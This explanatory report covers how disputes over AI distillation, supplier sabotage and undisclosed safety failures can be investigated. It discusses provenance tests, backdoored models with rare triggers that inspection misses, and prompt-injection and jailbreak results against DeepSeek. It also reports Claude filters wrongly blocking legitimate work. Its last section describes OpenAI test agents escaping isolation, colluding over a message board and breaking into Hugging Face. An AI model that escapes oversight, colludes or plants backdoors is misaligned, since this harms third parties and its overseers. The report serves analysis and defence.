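Finally, training on a rival's answers may have made little difference. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and used this to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. It later said its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Those experiments show that such gains are possible, but measuring the gain in Qwen would require training a second Qwen without Claude's answers, which only Alibaba could do. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it.

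### Looking for the teacher in the student

If the rival won't share its files, an investigator can examine its model instead. Researchers call this a provenance test, and the right test depends on whether the rival copied the weights of the developer's model or only its answers.

One way to test for copying is to compare the two models' weights. Training starts from random weights, so two models that began separately should match only in ways that any similar design would produce. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues used this to calculate how likely a match would be if two models had separate origins. Across 210 pairs drawn from 21 public models, they correctly identified every pair with a common origin. In *AWM* (2025), Zeng and colleagues correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs they tested. Even with no false positives in 90 unrelated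 pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases.

These tests can detect when a company has taken a published model, trained it further and renamed it. They can't detect distillation through an API, because the student model has its own weights from the start. Anthropic also keeps Claude's weights secret, so outsiders can't compare them with a rival's.

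*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the ability to send prompts. It checks whether a suspect model's outputs match the supposed parent's more often than unrelated models' outputs do. On collections of more than 600 models, 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the derived ones had inherited their parents' weights as well as their behaviour. A model of a different design trained on the parent's outputs would probably be harder to recognise.

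Style can mislead even when a detector has a very low measured error rate. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained software to distinguish texts by four families of models, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. It attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI. But the error rate came from tests on the families it was trained to distinguish, and R1 belonged to none of them. DeepSeek's explanation, that its web data was full of OpenAI's answers, would also account for the resemblance.

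A developer can plant a hidden marker in its model's answers before anyone copies them. For each token the model writes, software uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two equal groups and slightly favours one. Readers don't notice, but a model trained on the text picks up the preference. In 10,000 tokens from a model that wasn't trained on this text, about 5,000 should come from the favoured group, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,300 is six standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tests.

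*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that training a model on another model's watermarked text can leave a detectable signal. One experiment detected the signal with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, although only 5% of the training text was watermarked. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) found that a copier could remove the signal by paraphrasing the original model's answers before training on them. A strong signal is therefore good evidence that a model was trained on watermarked text, but a missing signal doesn't prove that it wasn't. The signal also can't show how the developer got the text, which might have come from a reseller or a public website.

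**Models that misname themselves.** A model's claim to be another company's model is weak evidence of copying, though users often treat it as a confession. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT after its release in December 2024. Li and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found such confusion in 7 of 27 models, and their comparison of outputs suggested that the models had made up the identities rather than been copied. The web is full of conversations in which an assistant says it is ChatGPT, so a model can learn the name even if nobody used OpenAI's API to train it. A developer who does copy a model can also delete its name from the training answers in a few minutes, so checking what a model calls itself may catch careless developers more often than dishonest ones.

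### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how a weight comparison can go wrong even when both models are public. In July 2025, an anonymous group, HonestAGI, published a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. API logs were irrelevant because the alleged copying involved reusing weights.

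HonestAGI examined the parts of each model that determine which earlier words it draws on. In each layer, it measured how widely the weights in those parts were spread around their average, which gave each model a profile from the first layer to the last. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the profiles, where 1 is a perfect match.

That figure is not conclusive, because correlation measures only whether two profiles rise and fall together. If the spreads in one four-layer model are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those in another are 2, 3, 5 and 6, the correlation is 0.99, although the spreads differ in every layer. Two unrelated models could have similar profiles because their developers used similar designs and training methods.

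The result therefore needs a comparison with unrelated models. In a GitHub reply that Chinese media attributed to Pangu's developers, the writers said the same method gave correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 for other pairs of models, such as Qwen and a model from the Chinese company Baichuan. If those figures are right, 0.927 is somewhat high but much weaker evidence of copying than it first appeared. However, Huawei's side chose the pairs, and a few pairs can't show how often unrelated models reach 0.93.

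Suppose a correlation that high turned up for 80% of derived models and 10% of unrelated ones. The likelihood ratio would be 8, and an observer who had put the chance that the model was derived at 10% would raise it to about 47%. If only 1% of unrelated models reached that correlation, the ratio would be 80 and the same observer would end at about 90%. Neither side published enough comparisons to choose between these cases.

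Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the day after the paper appeared. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had been trained on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code from other developers and said it had followed the licences. The copyright notices naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Pangu's files are therefore evidence of the code reuse the lab admitted, but little evidence of whether it copied the weights. Reuters could not reach HonestAGI or learn who was behind it, and Alibaba did not immediately comment.

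A person claiming to work on Pangu then alleged online that colleagues had repackaged rivals' models. An insider could have seen this happen, but the post was anonymous, and outsiders could not confirm that its author worked on Pangu.

Qwen 2.5 14B had a licence that let other companies build on it with proper notice, so the main issue was whether Huawei had told the truth about training its own model. Huawei had a commercial reason to say it had, since a model trained from scratch on its Ascend chips would advertise them. The charge has not been verified, but it could be. Independent researchers can download both models and run stronger weight comparisons, with many unrelated models as a baseline. Huawei could help by showing an outside examiner saved copies of Pangu from the first days of training, when a model trained from scratch should still be close to random.

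### Customers asked to prove a negative

Providers also accuse their own customers. On 24 November 2026, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Claude. The user said that Anthropic had given the company 24 hours to prove this, and that the company trained no models. The user suspected that the accusation was triggered by automatic tests that ran whenever the company changed its AI settings.

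*Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) makes clear that none of this is documented. The post's author was anonymous, did not publish Anthropic's message and did not return to the discussion. Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. A company that was distilling Claude could have written the same post, so the post is very weak evidence of a false accusation.

The explanation is plausible, though, because automatic tests send many similar requests and save the answers, as a copier does. Cornelißen thinks a stolen API key (the password that a customer's software uses) is another likely cause, because the thief's requests appear under the owner's name. The accused company could then be innocent even if the requests came through its account. The September report describes a trade in such keys, and Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for everything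 done through their accounts.

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, complained publicly the same week that Claude had blocked his work on set theory and flagged it as distillation. IT之家's *Epic CEO 斯威尼怒喷 Claude 是垃圾* notes that Sweeney, who worked on Epic's programming language, is familiar with formal logic. He said he typed prompts for only an hour or two a day through a company account. He later narrowed his complaint to the anti-distillation feature and praised Claude's best models, according to CafeF's *CEO Epic Games gọi một cơ chế quan trọng của Claude*.

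Sweeney told the story under his own name, and an hour or two of typing is very different from the campaigns Anthropic describes. A filter may have reacted to a request for step-by-step reasoning, which is a normal request to make of a mathematical assistant. But the Russian article *Anthropic заблокировала работу главы Epic Games в Claude* points out that only his version is public, so outsiders can't tell what triggered the block.

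False alarms like these are unavoidable when almost all customers are innocent. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are distilling its model. Its detector catches 99% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 guilty customers and about 1,000 innocent ones, so 9% of those flagged are guilty. If 10,000 of the million were distilling, the same detector would flag 9,900 guilty customers and 990 innocent ones, so 91% of those flagged would be guilty.

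A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If human reviewers confirm 90% of the guilty customers in the first example and clear 95% of the innocent ones, 89 guilty and 50 innocent customers remain accused, and the share of correct accusations rises from 9% to 64%. Reviewers who only look again at the pattern that set off the detector will probably clear far fewer innocent customers.

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. It put the safeguards' false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times. CafeF describes this as the share of harmless requests, not of customers, that the filter stops. If a filter stopped 0.1% of harmless requests at random, a customer who sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.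 In practice the errors would cluster, so most customers would see none while someone working on formal proofs would see several.

Anthropic measured both October figures itself. The fall in harvesting could look larger than it was if some copiers found methods that Anthropic no longer detected, and KultureGeek adds that they may have moved to other providers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block, even if Claude produces no answer. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* explains that this makes repeated attempts expensive for attackers, but that legitimate users may also have to pay.

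A company can't prove within 24 hours that no model anywhere has learned from its saved answers, but it can answer a specific charge. If the provider names the API key, the times and a sample of the suspicious requests, the company can match them to its own logs and show which test software sent them, or discover that a thief sent them. Cornelißen recommends separate keys for testing and for live products, so that a company can trace unusual traffic quickly. Sharing these details would reveal a little about the provider's detector, but far less than publishing its methods would. Sweeney at least knew that something had blocked him. He would have had nothing to contest if the penalty had been hidden, like the limits in Fable 5.

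Some defences don't require a developer to establish who is copying its model. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic extended to all API accounts a feature that stops users from editing the earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Help Net Security. Developers who use the API may have to adapt their software to it.

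## Whether a state can show that its AI supplier could sabotage it

A government that has built a supplier's chip or model into its own systems depends on a product it can only partly inspect. If it suspects the supplier, it has a harder problem than a developer that suspects a customer, because the developer can close the account. In 2025 and 2026, China suspected an American chip company of hiding controls in its products, American researchers looked for dangers in Chinese models, and the Pentagon declared one of its American suppliers a security risk.

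Officials in these disputes often treat three claims as one: that the supplier can interfere with the system, that it intends to, and that it has. Whether it can interfere depends on the product and the contract, so engineers can investigate this by finding out who can log in, who can send updates and who trained the model. To prove intent or actual interference, they need the evidence that the ByteDance case called for, such as altered files, access logs and signs of concealment.

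Nearly every supplier has some ability to interfere. A company that trains a model influences every answer the model gives, and a company that writes a chip's software can change what the chip does. Evidence that a supplier could interfere is therefore very weak evidence that it intends to. A state can still reasonably take precautions, since a defence ministry can't wait for a model to fail in battle, but it can do so without accusing anybody of planning sabotage.

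### What the Pentagon said Anthropic could do

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

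On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He formally issued it on 3 March under two statutes.

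Both statutes cover the risk of sabotage, so the Pentagon could use them without claiming that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. Section 4713 of title 41 is broader. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it applies to "any person", and its list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate".

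Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during military operations. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of "hidden biases or backdoors". The official record contained no explanation of how Anthropic would access a model running on the military's systems.

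The charge then changed in court. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he left this out and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, one it had secretly trained to fail or misbehave. They wrote that real-time access to the installed model was not the department's "true concern".

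### What Anthropic swore about its access

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a sworn statement that once Anthropic hands the military version of Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access the model, change it, switch it off or see the military's prompts. He said the installed model is static, so it cannot drift, and nobody can patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely.

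The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request. The government version has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't affect the model's answers. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract's ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Ramasamy works for the accused company, so his word alone is weak evidence. But the Pentagon and its contractors controlled the installed systems and had strong reason to contradict him if he was wrong. Assuming an 80% chance that they would have produced evidence of a remote connection if one existed, their failure to do so has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 (20% divided by 100%). An observer who began at even odds would then end with a probability of about 17% that the connection existed. The government's later retreat lowers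 that probability much further. Although no neutral engineer appears to have publicly inspected the system, very little evidence remains for the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of a battle.

The claim about poisoned updates is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic does train every new version. Ramasamy answered that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real work and comparing the answers with those of earlier models and of people. The court noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its record why this testing would be inadequate. Such tests should catch a model that has become generally worse or refuses ordinary military tasks. They could miss a flaw that appears only in response to a rare trigger, but the government conceded that this is true of any company's model.

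### How two courts reached opposite results

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks, not open disagreements over contract terms. She wrote that many technology suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update, and that Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and argued in public. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process.

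The evidence about intent was thin. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to another software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record didn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence or the morality of the operation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Michael also said that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. This supports his complaint that Anthropic wanted a say in operations, but it also suggests that the company wasn't planning to act in secret.

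The government's conduct also weakened its case. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close here". In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Someone who feared sabotage would be unlikely to do either. Officials may have disliked depending on Anthropic but wanted its technology badly enough to accept the risk, although that would undercut Michael's description of the risk as unacceptable.

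Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedure. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract for the Pentagon. Hegseth had also told Congress that milder measures were not reasonably available, but had not discussed any. These faults show that the Pentagon had not given the charge the independent check that might have exposed an error, though they don't show that the charge was false.

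The other case went straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, within the meaning of section 4713, by training it not to do certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said it had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

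Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis critical of the ruling, reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after installation. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. One known example, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, and nothing in the California record suggested malice.

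Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, an ordinary power that could make it a supply-chain risk under the majority's reading.

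| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last act in the list | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes, in effect, according to both courts | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| Result | California court ruled for Anthropic, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, September 2026 |
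| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The results conflict much less than the headlines suggest. Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged Claude or intended to. They disagreed over whether the Pentagon had punished the company for its speech, and the D.C. Circuit found that it had acted because contract negotiations failed. On sabotage, the courts mostly answered different questions because the statutes are worded differently. Readers could easily mistake the decision to uphold the "supply-chain risk" label for a finding about intent, which the majority said it didn't need to make.

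Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as active despite Anthropic's victory in California.

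### The best argument on each side

The government's best argument is that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Soldiers who need an answer from a model are left without one whether the reason for the refusal is principle or malice. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, also have to answer for a failed operation.

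The worry about hidden training limits became more reasonable after the designation. In June, the hidden limits in Fable 5 showed that Anthropic was once willing to weaken a model without telling the users affected. The Pentagon could not have relied on this in March. The limits also applied to a commercial model, and Anthropic had disclosed them in the model's system card, so they are not evidence that it would deceive the military.

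Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon labelled it a threat based on evidence of an ability that every supplier has. Its open refusal is also evidence against covert sabotage. A supplier planning to poison a military model would do better to accept the contract and keep quiet to stay trusted. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it objected to and offered to help with the move to another supplier. Its strong views about weapons do give it a more plausible motive than a supplier with no views, but Lin was right that the Pentagon never explained why those views would lead to secret sabotage.

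Both arguments can be right. As Lin said, the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude because it wanted a model without Anthropic's conditions. But it needed much better evidence to suggest that Anthropic might betray it.

### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

China's accusation against Nvidia also relied on what a supplier could do. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for China to comply with US export limits. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that the US government would let it resume sales of the chip.

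In its notice, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry tracking and positioning functions. It added that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". It told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. The notice did not name the experts or include any test results, chip diagrams or software that an outsider could examine.

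Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. The next week its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial that also ruled out kill switches and spyware. He argued that hackers could exploit any such control, because nobody can guarantee that only the intended government will use it. This is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia hadn't, and the company had billions of dollars of Chinese sales to protect.

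In May 2025, U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same idea. Supporters wanted to catch smugglers who bought chips in one country and moved them to China. The proposals suggest, if anything, that their sponsors didn't think the chips already had this function, though the sponsors might not have known about a secret one.

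The regulator also conflated location checks with remote control. A chip can help verify its location without giving anyone else control over it. One method is to send the chip a question that only it can answer and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the question was sent must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A kill switch would require a different function, one that stops the chip from working, and the consequences would be far more serious.

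Later reports showed that tracking was possible but did not establish the charge. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. These devices were not part of the chips. That December, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional software that could help customers verify their chips' location, initially for its newer Blackwell chips. This shows that Nvidia can build a location check, but software that customers choose to install is not evidence of a hidden function in the H20.

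No public demonstration of a backdoor in the H20 seems to have followed. That matters more here than in a case that rests on intercepted messages, because China had the chips, and its engineers could have activated a backdoor in their own laboratory and published the result without endangering an informant. They might have preferred to keep a real discovery secret, either to exploit it or to avoid revealing how well they can examine chips. Still, a regulator that wanted Chinese companies to stop buying the H20 would have gained a lot from a convincing demonstration.

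China had another reason to discourage purchases, since it wanted its companies to use domestic chips. As with Anthropic, this motive doesn't make the charge false. The parts about particular chips and software are unverified, but an independent laboratory could test them. A claim that some H20 somewhere contains a dormant function may be unverifiable in practice.

### What American testers found in Chinese models

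DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so foreign researchers can run them on their own machines. An accuser can therefore gather much more evidence than the Pentagon or China's regulator had published. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

CrowdStrike's researchers ran the full R1 model themselves, which ruled out interference by filters on DeepSeek's servers. They gave it ordinary programming tasks with and without details that should not have affected the code, such as who the program was for or where the customer was based, and compared the results. They tested several Western models in the same way.

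Without any trigger, 19% of R1's programs contained vulnerabilities. This rose to 27.2% when the researchers said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In one longer example, R1 built an application for a Uyghur community centre that let anyone see users' data because it had no proper login checks. A similar application for a football fan club didn't have such severe faults.

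R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in about 45% of attempts. Sometimes it had worked out a full plan in its reasoning before it refused. Since the researchers were running the weights themselves, the refusals had to come from the model and not from a filter. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", a misleading name because nobody outside can operate it.

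The difference in vulnerability rates needs to be replicated. Distinguishing 19% from 27.2% takes about 410 runs of each version, by the earlier formula for comparing two failure rates. The researchers also tried many triggers, and the largest difference among many comparisons usually exaggerates the true effect. A second team could choose the Tibet wording in advance, run it on new tasks and have people check the faults without knowing which prompt produced them. Anyone with enough computing power could do this, so the finding is easier to check than most accusations between the two countries.

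If the finding holds up, the subject of a request affects the security of R1's code. CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write insecure code for these groups. They suggested that training to satisfy Chinese rules on political content had given the model negative associations with certain words, and that these associations affected the code it wrote. They had no access to DeepSeek's training records and presented this as a hypothesis.

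An unintended side effect is also a more plausible explanation than a deliberate plan. A saboteur who wanted to harm Tibetan organisations would have little reason to expect them to identify themselves in their programming prompts, and raising the share of vulnerable programs from 19% to 27% would be a very unreliable way to harm them. The distinction matters less to the customer, because a faulty login check exposes users' data whether or not the fault was deliberate. Checking all generated code for faults would be a better precaution than avoiding the word "Tibet", since nearly a fifth of R1's programs were vulnerable without it.

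The American government has run broader tests. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on performance, cost, security and political bias. In the security tests, CAISI examined whether attackers could take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models.

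CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. When testers used it, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses matter to anyone who wants to give the model access to email or files. But they would let any criminal misuse the model, and they gave DeepSeek no special access. They are evidence of poor protection, which is a different charge from sabotage or a backdoor.

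Soon after the evaluation came out, Eric Hartford, a developer who modifies and releases open models, objected that CAISI had found no malicious code, backdoor or secret transfer of data, and was presenting ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national threat. He was right that CAISI found no backdoor, but the evaluation is still useful to a buyer. Two weeks before the evaluation, DeepSeek had written in its *Nature* paper that R1's built-in safety was only moderate and that a separate risk-control system improved it. A company that downloads the weights has to supply that system itself.

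CAISI is also an interested party. It is part of the Commerce Department, which controls American chip exports, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That interest is a reason to repeat the tests, which outsiders can do because the weights are public.

### Why a clean inspection proves so little

An inspector who finds a backdoor can often prove that it exists by using it once. If a secret phrase makes a model write a faulty password check, she can give other people the phrase and let them watch. She may still be unable to show who planted the backdoor or whether they meant harm, since an engineer might, for example, have left a hidden maintenance account in a product by mistake.

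An inspector who finds nothing has a much weaker result. Suppose she gives a model 3,000 prompts and sees no sabotage. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, she can be 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than 0.1% of similar requests. But this limit doesn't apply to requests unlike the ones she tested. If the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular sequence of six words, ordinary prompts will almost never trigger it.

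The inspector can't try every sequence of words either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ sequences of six, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take roughly 500 billion years. She can do far better by guessing likely triggers, such as dates, place names or the names of weapons, but a careful saboteur would choose something else.

Inspecting a model's internals gives a state only limited help. Inspectors can read ordinary program code line by line, although they may overlook a well-disguised fault. A model's behaviour is spread over all its weights, and researchers can explain only part of what the weights do. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant some flaws that no feasible amount of testing will find. This does not show that anyone has planted such a flaw in Claude or DeepSeek-R1.

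Chips are also hard to inspect. One from the H20's generation can contain about 80 billion transistors, and examining them closely usually destroys the chip, so the inspector has to assume that the other chips match the one she examined. The manufacturer can also change the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, after the inspection.

A state that demands proof that a product contains no backdoor is therefore asking for something an honest supplier can't provide. The supplier can answer only a specific charge, like the customer who said Anthropic had demanded proof that his company wasn't distilling Claude. If the regulator names a chip, a firmware version and a suspected command, engineers from both sides can send the command and see what happens.

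### Making intent matter less

States can often avoid the question of intent by limiting what a supplier can do. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that a supplier will attempt sabotage in a given year, and that an attempt would succeed half the time. The yearly risk of successful sabotage is then 1%. If new controls cut the chance of success to 5%, the risk falls to 0.1%. To get the same reduction by investigating the supplier's motives, the government would have to lower its estimate of the chance of an attempt from 2% to 0.2%, which no amount of testimony is likely to justify.

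Running the model on the customer's own machines removes the supplier's simplest methods of sabotage. The supplier can't cut off access, read the prompts or quietly substitute another model. This works best if the machines have no outside connection, because the supplier then can't send commands to the model or chips. A date or words in an ordinary document could still trigger a flaw planted in advance. The customer also needs a contractual right to keep using the model if the relationship ends, or the supplier could end its use by withdrawing permission.

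Customer-approved updates deal with changes made later. The customer keeps the installed version until it has tested the new one on its own tasks and is satisfied with it. It can record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, and check that the version it installs is the one it tested. Attestation extends this kind of check to what a machine is running. Testing delays updates, which can be dangerous when an update repairs a security hole, because the hole stays open until the customer approves the repair.

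A hardware buyer can choose sample chips at random and have its own laboratory examine them, control which firmware they run, and watch for unexpected network traffic. Random selection stops the supplier from preparing a clean chip for the inspector. These checks don't rule out a dormant flaw, but a saboteur has to hide it from several different checks. Using products from more than one supplier also limits the damage, provided the products don't share a component.

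According to Anthropic's unrebutted account, the Pentagon already had much of this protection because it used a fixed model that Anthropic couldn't reach and tested each replacement before approving it. The main remaining risks were that a future version would have a hidden flaw or that the model would refuse a task Anthropic had trained it to avoid. Testing on realistic missions would probably reveal the refusals, and a second supplier's model could take over those tasks. To guard against a hidden flaw, the Pentagon could keep people in charge of the decisions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, as it would need to with any supplier's model.

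## Whether outsiders can find safety failures that a developer has not disclosed

A customer who tests a model can learn how it behaves now, but not what went wrong while the developer was building it. Developers run new models internally before releasing them, and if a model does something dangerous during that period, the only record may be the developer's own logs. One such failure became known in July 2026 because it damaged another company, which had kept good records.

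### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems and reached internal data and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the operation to a system of AI agents, which are models that run commands and use software on their own. The company recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it accused nobody by name. It did not know which model the agents used, and suggested that it could have been either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted one that anybody could download.

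The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws, and on 20 July they found signs that agents taking the test had broken into Hugging Face. They told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

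Connecting the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents took records from both companies. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but had not identified who was running the agents. OpenAI could see that its agents had gone where they shouldn't, but on 19 July it had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

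Matching credentials alone could be a coincidence, since two intruders can steal the same password. The matching server name and storage account are much less likely to be coincidences. Suppose an unrelated intrusion would produce the matching credentials one time in 10 and the other two matches one time in 100. If these coincidences are independent, the matches together have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which turns odds of 1 to 50 into 20 to 1. OpenAI's admission removed most of the remaining doubt, because a company has little reason to confess to a break-in it didn't commit.

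Outsiders can check more of Hugging Face's account of the attack than of OpenAI's. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the analysis Hugging Face published on 29 July contains code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report is almost entirely prose and omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

### What the outside investigators could see

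OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven questions that the researchers had agreed on with OpenAI. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

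They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

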